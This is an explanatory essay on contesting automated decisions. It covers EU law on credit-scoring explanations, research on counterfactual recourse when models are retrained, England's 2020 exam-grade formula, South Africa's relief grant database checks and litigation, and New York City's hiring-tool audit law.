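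In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the same court decided in February 2025 how much an agency has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula did not meet this standard. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

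"Actually applied" is a good standard for exposing a misleading explanation, but an accurate explanation of an outdated model can meet it. The agency could describe exactly how short contracts raise her score without mentioning that it last tested that link before the recovery. Recital 71 of the GDPR addresses the problem more directly by calling for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors. Freiesleben and colleagues cite it in arguing that applicants should learn how uncertain the decision in their own case is. However, recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties by themselves. The EU's AI Act separately provides a right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

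In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The right to human intervention would remain. The existing wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a new one. Britain has already replaced its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides similar safeguards.

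### What a human reviewer has to do

A lender can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision, so whether the article applies depends on what that employee does. European data protection authorities advise that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

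In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in a case that tests the same question with much more money at stake. The fine is under appeal, so the standard is not settled, but the size of the fine gives other companies a reason to check what their reviewers do.

Even a conscientious reviewer may not help the applicant on short contracts. If he sees only her file and her 14% score, he will confirm the refusal because the file is accurate and the score is above the 10% cutoff. To help her, he needs recent repayment figures for people like her and permission to override the score based on them. The guidance's phrase "all the relevant data" could cover such figures, but companies usually take it to mean the applicant's file.

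### Advice that fails when the lender retrains

The EU court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what computer scientists call a *counterfactual explanation*. In its simplest form, a program searches for the smallest change to her features that would turn the refusal into an approval. If x is her present features and d measures distance, the program looks for the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) among all those the model accepts. For her, the change might be a permanent contract, which would lower the model's estimate from 14% to 9%.

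An explanation of why credit was refused can also tell the applicant what to change, and she may spend a year acting on that advice. By then, the lender may have retrained its model. In an early study, *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju measured how often the advice still works. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for everyone it rejected. Then they trained the same type of model on a second dataset and counted how many of those people it would reject even if they had followed the advice exactly.

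They used three pairs of datasets. Bail records from 1978 and 1980 represented a change over time, and school records from Jordan and Kuwait represented a change of place. The third pair was a well-known German credit dataset before and after another researcher corrected errors in it. The table shows the share of advice that failed when the program searched for the nearest counterfactual.

| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | Credit, before and after correction |
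|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | under 1% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | under 1% | 30% | 0% |

The logistic regression model was 94% accurate on the 1978 bail data and its successor was 95% accurate on the 1980 data, yet nearly all the advice failed. A lender that checked only accuracy could retrain its model, see a slight improvement and not know that it had broken its word to almost everyone it had advised.

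The figures are too erratic to support an estimate for any real lender. The school datasets had fewer than 130 pupils each and came from different countries, Jordan and Kuwait, so they don't represent people who get advice and later reapply in the same place. In the credit data, 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would be right 70% of the time, and several of the credit models did worse. With a second method, which suggests only feature values that already occur in the data, the support vector machine's failure rate on the credit data went from 0% to 100%.

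It is clearer why the advice fails so easily than how often it fails. The smallest change that would win approval puts people only just past the model's boundary between refusal and approval, so a small movement of the boundary puts them back on the wrong side. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case, in which the boundary moves against applicants by a distance δ and the margins by which people clear it follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ. The share of advice that fails is then 1 − e^(−ρδ). If the boundary moves by half the average margin, 39% of the advice fails. If it moves by the whole average margin, 63% does. Safer advice requires a bigger change, which is harder for the applicant to make.

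The decision boundary can move even if the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. In an experiment with artificial data, Rawal and colleagues kept the rule that determined the outcome fixed and changed only the mix of cases. As the average values of the features rose, more of the advice failed, even though every model was over 99% accurate. Because the rule was fixed, each failure meant that either the first model's advice or the second model's rejection was wrong, and an applicant cannot tell which.

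### When people follow the advice

The advice can also change the conditions, much as the hypothetical lender's use of footwear did. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that screens candidates for software jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are active on the code-sharing website GitHub. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active there, some will use a tool that posts automatically every day. GitHub activity then stops indicating skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects the same people again.

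A degree can make someone a better programmer, while GitHub activity is mostly a result of being one. König and colleagues tested three ways of generating advice that treat this difference differently:

- Nearest counterfactuals ignore it.
- *Causal recourse* takes account of how changing one feature affects others, but still aims only to change the model's prediction.
- *Improvement-focused recourse* looks for the cheapest action that is likely to make the person qualified.

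The researchers tested the three methods on artificial data and on a college admissions dataset, in which the model predicts first-year grades. In the admissions setting, after the model was retrained on a mix of the original cases and people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% with either of the first two methods. With improvement-focused advice, it stayed the same in every setting. The researchers had made it easier to change a symptom of ability than a cause, and the first two methods do worst under that condition, so the 80% drop is more an example of the risk than an estimate of its usual size. They also had to assume how the features cause one another, which a real lender seldom knows.

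Sound advice can also fail when the model is retrained on people who followed it. In another of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those with one are qualified. The company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to lack an unrecorded trait, the ability to work independently. They all then get degrees, which helps some of them, but only 18% of the group end up qualified. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among degree holders with GitHub activity falls from 55% to 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone in that category, including those who already had degrees.

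The company caused this concept shift, and the new rejections are epistemically correct by its own threshold. König and colleagues prove that advice avoids this problem if, once a person's new features are known, also knowing whether they acquired them by following advice would not change the prediction. A lender would have to ask whether people who took a permanent job on its advice repay as reliably as people who already had one.

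### Should a lender honour its advice?

Neither the American notice nor the European right to information obliges a lender to approve an applicant who later fixes the stated reason for her refusal, for example by moving from short contracts to a permanent one. However, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, adopt the view that advice about what to change is an implicit contract, and that someone who meaningfully carries it out should get the favourable decision.

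Most researchers have tried to protect applicants by making the advice more cautious. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, describes a method that recommends only changes that would satisfy many different models that fit the data almost equally well. Ganesh and colleagues tested this method and two others in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. Advice that was more likely to still work after the model was retrained tended to push people closer to the typical profile of successful applicants, which is usually that of the majority. In most of the datasets, more reliable advice also went with a wider gap between groups in how much applicants would have to change, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each group was refused.

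They propose instead that the lender build several equally good models when it retrains and choose the one that keeps the most advice valid. If a randomly chosen model would accept an applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models accepts her is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 50% and three models, that is 87.5%. The real gain is smaller because the lender can use only one model for everybody, and the model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most when about half the advice would have stayed valid anyway, and hardly at all when nearly all of it would have failed.

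The new models in these experiments were trained on the other half of the same dataset, so nothing in the world had changed. In that situation, a lender has no good excuse for refusing the woman who took its advice and spent a year getting a permanent job. If two models are equally accurate and only one accepts her, choosing the other for no reason is careless. The same is true under covariate shift, when new kinds of applicants arrive but she is as good a risk as the lender told her she would be. A model that now refuses her has probably got worse at judging people like her.

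Concept shift is harder. Suppose a recession raises the risk for people with her new features from 9% to 12%. If the lender honours its advice to 100 such people, it should expect three more defaults than it would have when it gave the advice. Honouring the advice may also harm the borrowers who default, and Ganesh and colleagues point out that lending to someone with very little chance of repaying can be predatory. But the lender knows when it will retrain, monitors the economy as part of its business and can spread the loss over thousands of loans, whereas she cannot spread the loss of a year. It seems fair for the lender to carry the risk for a limited time.

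A lender could put an expiry date on its advice. For example, it could promise to approve a refused applicant if she gets a permanent contract within twelve months and nothing else in her file gets worse. Banks already make mortgage offers that stay valid for a few months. Lenders bound by such promises might advise fewer people or ask more of them. Even so, applicants are better off knowing how long the advice holds than having to guess.

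### Errors somewhere nearby

The applicant on short contracts needs to get the refusal overturned, not advice. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an absurdity in a model is usually weaker evidence than it looks, so explanations that reveal absurdities may help her less than many researchers have assumed.

They trained a decision tree on the German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted if he had asked for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a better risk. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right and the only mistake is an approval that nobody received. (The tree was a deliberately poor one, and its accuracy of 68% was below the 70% from approving everyone.)

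Freiesleben and colleagues call this *somewhere contestability*, meaning that the model makes a wrong decision about some case close to the applicant's. They prove similar results for two other popular kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person, and may show that a higher income counts against her. That proves only that the model gives a wrong probability for some similar case, perhaps by too little to change any decision. Anchors are rules that almost guarantee a particular result, such as refusal for everyone with a low bank balance who wants a loan for more than 31 months. Such a rule may conflict with a sound reason for accepting some of these people, but the model's mistake may again concern a similar applicant instead of this one. All three results assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, though it often isn't.

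Most models make errors somewhere near most people, so a lender could admit that its model makes errors near an applicant and still keep its decision. An absurd explanation may still be enough to start a review, the lower of the two standards Huang and Grote distinguish. A bank that saw the 1,344 case, for example, would probably want to look into it.

### Three kinds of evidence after a concept shift

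Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a lender's decision under the lender's own principles. They did not design these for conditions that change after the model is trained, but the example of the applicant on short contracts shows how well each kind works when that happens.

Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random number used to start training. Different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions on some applicants. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her. A model picked at random from the 100 had a 70% chance of being wrong if she should have been accepted, and a 30% chance if she should have been refused. The chance of error was therefore at least 30%, which is a good reason to review the decision.

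All 100 models might refuse the applicant on short contracts because they all learned from the same data, collected before her trade recovered. The minimum chance of error is then zero, which is still true as a minimum but useless, since all 100 models are wrong about her. Worse, the lender could present their agreement as proof that the decision was safe. Comparing old models with ones trained only on recent loans would be more informative, if the lender had enough recent loans.

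If the lender recorded an applicant's income incorrectly and the model accepts her with the correct figure, the lender should reverse the refusal. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has an outdated debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation might reveal the mistake if it happened to mention that ratio, but it would be far simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

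Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is correct. After a concept shift it may not be, so its output for the corrected figures could also be wrong. This hardly weakens the applicant's position in a dispute, because a lender that rejects the new output has to admit that its model is unreliable. But she can use this kind of evidence only if her file contains a mistake, and after a pure concept shift every figure in it can be accurate.

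People can contest a decision with evidence the model did not consider. A student accused of cheating can show her drafts, and a borrower can show a signed contract for two years of work. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence* if considering it would change the decision. They prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the probabilities are correct both with and without the extra evidence.

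This is her best chance, because she can bring facts that are newer than the training data. Suppose that people who repay are twice as likely to have such a contract as people who default, whatever the rest of their file shows. The contract then halves her odds of default, which lowers the model's estimate from 14% to 7.5%. That is below the lender's threshold, so she gets the loan even though nobody has noticed that her trade recovered.

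But the same evidence can mislead a lender if the shift went the other way, because it doesn't correct the outdated estimate the lender starts from. If the trade had declined and the true risk for people like her had risen to 25%, the contract would lower it only to 14%. A lender that started from the outdated 14% would calculate 7.5% and approve a loan it should refuse under its own rule.

She could also dispute the starting point by showing that defaults in her trade have fallen. Freiesleben and colleagues define overruling evidence as further features of the individual, so this stretches the idea, but today's date can count as such a feature. Her risk is 6% given her features and the date, while a model that ignores the date gives 14%. This argument is hard to make in practice because lenders rarely have a formula for evidence outside the model. The two sides therefore have to negotiate,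 and she would be relying on newspaper reports while the bank has a numerical estimate.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how people with her features have repaid since the recovery. The lender refuses all of them, so it would have to create that record, which it could do by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 200 loans to people like her, it should expect about 28 defaults if their risk is still 14% and about 12 if it has fallen to 6%, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. The experiment costs money, and a careful lender would limit it to people not far above the threshold. The lender would also find customers it has been turning away for no reason.

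### Letting applicants question the model

An applicant who receives only one explanation depends on the lender to choose it. Huang and Grote propose that she instead be allowed to test a limited number of cases of her choice on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want something similar so that people can check the effect of wrong data.

Huang and Grote's main example is Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder who sued because an algorithm used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. An employer might have told him, truthfully but unhelpfully, that he would have got an interview if he had a PhD. If he could have queried the model himself, he could have asked whether a better test score would have changed the result. He could also have tested several suspicions together, which matters because a model might reject an applicant it would accept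 only if he were both white and male. With five such characteristics, there are already 31 combinations to check.

The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. Applicants may also waste the few they get. Behm might not have realised that his diagnosis was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers who know the law, the field and the model to help people choose their questions. They admit that this costs money and may help people game the model, and they do not say how much cost is reasonable.

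Queries can reveal a change in the model. If the woman on short contracts saves the answers she gets in March and gets different answers to the same questions in September, the lender has altered something and she can ask what. Like any explanation of the model, though, queries can't reveal a concept shift.

A case worker could go further, because he sees more than one applicant. One person with a new two-year contract is an exception, but if thirty applicants from the same trade were refused, most of them with full order books and no missed payments elsewhere, he would have reason to ask the lender when it last checked the risk for that trade.

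## Mass errors and appeals: England's 2020 exam grades and South Africa's relief grant

A case worker who sees thirty similar refusals can question the method behind them. In 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set grades for hundreds of thousands of students. South Africa's benefits agency has used database checks since the same year to decide relief grant applications from millions of people. Each method failed many people at once. Neither is a machine-learning model like those in the earlier cases, but both show how appeals designed for occasional mistakes work when the method is at fault.

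### How England awarded grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, including GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which decide most university places. Ministers still wanted pupils to get grades, with a similar spread to other years. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest.

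The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so accepting the grades would have favoured pupils with optimistic teachers. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings of pupils but, for most classes, replaced their grades with ones calculated by a formula.

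For A levels, the formula started from a school's results in the subject over the previous three years. The interim report gives the example of a school with 89 past pupils. The last column of the table applies their results to an imagined class of 30.

| Grade | Past pupils | Share with this grade or higher | Grades for a class of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 6.7% | 2 |
| A | 11 | 19.1% | 4 |
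| B | 21 | 42.7% | 7 |
| C | 28 | 74.2% | 9 |
| D | 13 | 88.8% | 5 |
| E | 6 | 95.5% | 2 |
| U (fail) | 4 | 100% | 1 |

The formula then allowed for a stronger or weaker class. Let c be the share of past pupils who got a certain grade or higher. National data give a prediction of that share from pupils' earlier exam results, both for the past pupils (p) and for this year's class (q). If r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results are on record, then

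new share = c + r(q − p).

Suppose the predicted share at A or above, based on national data, is 20% for the past pupils and 25% for the new class, and everyone's earlier results are on record. The school's share at A or above then rises from 19.1% to 24.1%, so the class gets about seven such grades instead of six.

Finally, pupils received grades in the order of their teachers' ranking, with the highest grades going to those at the top. Exam boards could also move the grade boundaries to keep national results in line with other years. Without any adjustment, the pupil ranked 30th in the imagined class would fail because 4 of the 89 earlier pupils had failed.

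A pupil's own GCSE results helped set the grades available to her class but did not affect her rank within it. Ofqual's reason was statistically sound, because earlier results predict a group's performance much better than one pupil's. But her rank was then almost the only thing about her that determined which of those grades she got.

Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades for small groups, generally those with fewer than 15 pupils, because no statistical model can reliably predict grades for groups that small. This was reasonable for each small class, but teachers tended to be optimistic, so a pupil could get a better grade just by taking a subject that few others at her school had chosen.

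### A test with better rankings than teachers could supply

Ofqual compared eleven versions of its method by using each to predict the 2019 results, which it already knew. Over 90% of the chosen version's predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten candidates in a subject. For GCSEs, which have more grades, 12 of 22 subjects reached that level.

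"Within one grade" is a lenient measure. At the example school, predicting a C for everybody would have been within one grade for 62 of the 89 pupils, or 70%. The measure also counts a B instead of an A as a success, although a pupil can lose her university place over that difference.

A bigger problem is that Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so its test ranked pupils by their exam marks. The test therefore shows how well the formula would work if teachers ranked every pupil perfectly. In 2020 the formula had to use rankings from teachers who did not know how their pupils would have done in the exams. Ofqual could not measure the effect of this shift between test and use because there were no 2020 exam results. It acknowledged the assumption of perfect ranking when it concluded that the formula was about as accurate as ordinary exam marking.

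The 2020 grades also differed from ordinary marking because there was no exam paper to review. In a normal year, a pupil who doubts her grade can ask for a review of the marking, and the examiner can look at what she wrote.

### Why a correct total did not help the pupil

Exam boards issued A-level results on 13 August 2020. About 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' grades. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of all grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and the share of grades at A or above was only 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. The formula had largely met the standard ministers had set.

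But matching the national totals does not show whether the right pupils got the grades. Suppose teachers ranked a pupil ninth in a class of 30, and an exam would have put her third. She gets a B instead of an A, and someone else gets her A. Swapping the two grades would not change the school's or the country's totals, so comparing them with earlier years could not reveal the mistake. If a school had produced no A* grades in three years and its new class had ordinary GCSE results, even an exceptional pupil had almost no chance of getting one.

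The rules did not let a pupil appeal by herself. Her school could ask the exam board to check for wrong data or a mistake in applying the procedure. It could also argue that its past results were a poor guide to the 2020 class, for example because it was a boys' school that had started admitting girls. But without alleging bias or other misconduct, nobody could argue that her teachers had ranked her too low, or that she would have done better in an exam. The right to human review in European data protection law offered little help, because Ofqual maintained that the teachers' involvement meant the grades were not automated decisions.

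The rules also kept changing. Ofqual updated its appeals guidance, a *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), two days before the results. The government then promised that pupils could use their results from mock exams, which schools set for practice. Ofqual published conditions for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

Pupils could also seek recourse by sitting an exam in the autumn, but this came too late for most university courses starting that year. The exam did not show whether the August grade had been right.

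On 17 August, after protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual stopped relying on the calculated grades. Every pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, without having to prove anything (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This led to the unfairness Ofqual had tried to prevent, because pupils whose teachers had graded strictly now had to compete with pupils whose teachers had been generous.

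### South Africa's grant and the old records behind it

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with less than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also checks their bank accounts every month.

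Using an old record to apply an income limit assumes that the applicant's circumstances have not changed. Suppose a woman loses her job in January and applies in March, while the unemployment insurance database still lists her as employed. The record may have been correct when an official entered it, but using it now gives the wrong answer about whether she needs help.

The bank check uses newer data but wrongly counts some deposits as income. If an applicant borrows R300 and her sister sends R400 for a child's school uniform, her account shows R700 in deposits, which is over the limit. The challengers in court also complained that the check can count the same money twice when one member of a household passes it to another.

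In April 2022 the government made applications online-only and gave the bank check priority if the two sources disagreed. It also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. According to Judge Leonard Twala's ruling in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), applications fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. But the lower income limit must explain part of it, because someone with R500 a month no longer qualified. After a legal challenge, the government raised the limit to R624, and by March 2023 it was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applications.

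A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal. She could submit only evidence she had already given SASSA with her application, and the application form had no place for extra documents, so the woman who lost her job in January couldn't send a letter from her former employer. Briefly News' *SASSA Confirms SRD Grant Payment Dates for November and Extension Until 2028* reports that she also had to appeal each month's refusal separately. An outdated record could therefore lead to twelve appeals a year, each over R370.

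Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the challengers say the databases wrongly exclude 33% of people and 99% of appeals fail. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit. But if the exclusion figure is even roughly right, the high failure rate of appeals is poor evidence that SASSA's decisions were sound, because a tribunal that looks only at the original information will usually repeat the original mistake.

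### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025, Judge Twala ruled that much of the system was unconstitutional. He accepted that a programme this large needs protection against fraud, but held that the checks must be reasonable and fair, and that the government must not use them to save money by excluding eligible people.

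Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable. The government argued that applicants should keep their records up to date. Twala called this absurd, because the databases belong to the government. He also noted that the government had not contradicted the sworn statements of people it had refused because of outdated entries. SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports.

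He concluded that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but on Twala's figures it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. That gap shows a motive for keeping faulty checks, but it is weaker evidence that officials designed them to limit numbers, since a government can also run a bad system through haste or neglect.

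Twala limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. He struck down both kinds of automated check, and ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices and to allow new evidence on appeal. He also found the R624 limit and the R370 payment too low, and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising them.

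Striking down the checks leaves SASSA relying mainly on what applicants declare. A narrower order could have let it treat a database match as a reason to ask questions, but not to refuse. The challengers had suggested, as an alternative, that SASSA ignore the bank check until the court was satisfied that the agency had fixed the faults.

None of the High Court's orders have taken effect, because in South Africa an appeal normally suspends them. Twala allowed the government to appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer accepted at the hearing that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that those people could appeal and have the information corrected. That defence requires appeals to allow new evidence, and the regulations Twala reviewed did not allow it.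 The judges still had not ruled on 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant.

### Reopening past decisions

Even if the government loses, people SASSA refused in 2022 or 2023 may get nothing for those months. Twala's order does not require SASSA to redo past refusals, and the challengers did not ask for that. South African courts generally treat an official decision as valid until a court sets it aside, so somebody would have to reopen those cases.

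The agency would first have to decide which period to review. This was easy in England, where the formula produced all the A-level grades at once. In South Africa, each fault has its own dates. For example, the ban on new evidence in appeals began in August 2021, and the rule that the bank check overrides the databases began in April 2022. When the fault is an outdated employment record, the period differs for each applicant, starting when the applicant lost their job and ending when the database was updated.

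A database updated two years too late for a decision can still help SASSA review it. If SASSA refused someone in March 2023 because of an old employment record, the updated database may now show that her job ended that January. SASSA could check old refusals against current records and find many such cases without asking anyone to apply. It would still miss people whose records nobody corrected.

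For a predictive model, reviewers have to estimate the start of the affected period from the model's errors. A hospital that monitors its sepsis alert with a CUSUM chart can use the last date on which the running total was zero. This estimate will often be some way off, so it makes sense to include decisions made before that date in the review. Staff will spend some time checking a few sound decisions, but they will be less likely to leave wrong ones in place.

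Next, the agency has to notify the people affected. A useful notice would say which decision is in doubt, what was wrong with the method and whether the person needs to do anything. English pupils didn't have to apply for their new grades, but universities also needed to know the new grades because they had already turned some pupils down. SASSA could send messages to refused applicants, though some will have changed their phone numbers. It has no list of people who could not apply online, so it could reach them only through radio, local offices and community groups. Campaigners put this group at about 14% of those eligible, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

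Many of the people it reaches will have missed their deadline. Someone refused the grant in March 2023 had to appeal by June, before the challengers had gone to court and about nineteen months before Twala ruled. A deadline is fair if a person can discover the grounds for appeal in time. This applicant could not have known from her refusal that the databases were unreliable for everyone, so the 90 days should start when SASSA tells her about the fault. The best argument against this is that other people may have relied on the old decision. That matters for university places, which are limited, but much less for a cash payment. The Treasury can reasonably worry about the total bill, but South African courts can limit how far back a ruling of invalidity applies.

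The remedy can be to redo the decisions, reverse them all or pay compensation. England could not redo its grades, because nobody could find out how pupils would have done in exams they never sat, so it reversed every reduction and let pupils keep a calculated grade if it was higher. This was fair to people who had done nothing wrong and had already made plans.

South Africa can redo many of its decisions because old bank statements still exist. Whether it should redo them or simply reverse every refusal depends on what share of the refusals were wrong. In 2021, researchers at the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit estimated that SASSA had falsely rejected about 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. This is the figure usually cited, but it is a share of eligible applicants. The same estimate suggested that nearly all the refusals were wrong. It drew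 on conversations with officials and predates the 2022 rules, so it does not establish how many later refusals were wrong.

In March 2023, SASSA did not approve 5.7 million applications. Paying every one of those applicants the grant, then R350, would cost about R2 billion for that month. If nearly all of them were eligible, checking each case would waste time and money. If only a third were, two-thirds of the R2 billion would go to people who did not qualify. SASSA could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about three percentage points by having staff examine a random sample of 1,000.

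Back payments should also allow for inflation. Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice told SABC News that the original R350 would be worth over R470 in 2026 if it had kept pace with prices. Paying someone R350 now for a month in 2020 would replace only about three-quarters of what they lost. No payment can make up for months without food, and a higher grade could not fully make up for the university place an English pupil lost that autumn.

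### One person's appeal or a case for everyone

An appeal suits a mistake that concerns one person. For example, only the relief grant applicant can explain that R400 in her account was for her sister's child. But she can win at most R370, so no lawyer could afford to take such cases one at a time, and she has to do the work herself. Winning also doesn't help the next applicant with the same problem.

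The state also lacked the capacity to hear every appeal. Its lawyer told the appeal court that about 15 million people were on the system and that having staff process their applications would lead to "administrative paralysis". The same objection applies to relying on appeals. If everyone without an approval in March 2023 had appealed, and a tribunal member had spent ten minutes on each case, that month's cases would have taken more than 500 years of full-time work. Individual appeals therefore cannot correct a mass error if most of the people affected appeal.

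The group challenge needed two organisations, their lawyers and 79 affidavits from grant applicants. If it succeeds, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026). Much of that increase would come from a higher income limit, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people the faulty checks excluded. The organisations could also use research on the databases as a whole, which a person appealing over her own R370 could hardly gather or present.

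The main drawback of the group challenge is delay. An eligible person whom SASSA refused every month from July 2023, when the case began, to November 2026 has missed out on about R15,000. A victory, like Ewert's in Canada, would also not settle any individual's case.

English pupils got a remedy in four days without a court ruling. They all received their grades on the same morning, the press was watching, and universities needed an answer within weeks. South African grant applicants lack these advantages. Their refusals arrive month by month, and they have little political influence. Their best protection would be a rule that once a court or the agency finds a fault common to many decisions, the agency must search its records for the people affected and correct their cases. Appeals would then be left for people whose circumstances remain in dispute.

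## Hiring and investment screening when the supplier changes the model

An agency that wants to correct past decisions has to know when its method went wrong. An employer that rents hiring software may be unable to tell, because the provider can replace the model without renaming the product. New York City requires employers to have such tools audited for bias, and each audit is valid for a year. Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model can change much sooner than that.

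### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows an employer or employment agency to use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The employer has these duties even if another company built the tool.

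According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the law applies only if the tool's output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight therefore needs no audit.

The auditor must be independent and, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains, has to assess the tool's effect by sex, race and ethnicity. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. An invented employer with 700 applicants might have these results:

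| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Moved forward by the tool | 200 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |

According to ADP TotalSource (2026), the auditor must also repeat the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Amsterdam's auditors could not check such combinations from single-characteristic totals. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

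The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, even though American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The ratio is also imprecise for small employers. With 700 applicants, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 0.80 runs from about 0.68 to 0.95.

ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* forbids employers from continuing to use a tool more than a year after its last audit. Suppose the employer in the example has its audit in March, and in April the provider installs a new model that selects 50% of men but only 30% of women. The true ratio is now 0.60, but the employer's website shows 0.80 until the following March. Someone could argue that the employer is using a different tool, which needs its own audit, but the rule has no test for how much a tool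 can change before it counts as a new one.

Even when an employer first uses a tool, the audit may not cover the employer's own applicants. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' past applicants, and the auditor can use test data if there are too few real cases. The employer then has the same problem that Canada's prison service had with Ewert, because nobody has tested the tool on the people it will assess.

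### Enforcement that depends on employers coming forward

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how DCWP enforces the law. His auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one. The audit shows that DCWP's reviews missed problems that other officials could find, but it does not give a rate of non-compliance for the city, because it covered few companies and the breaches were only possible ones.

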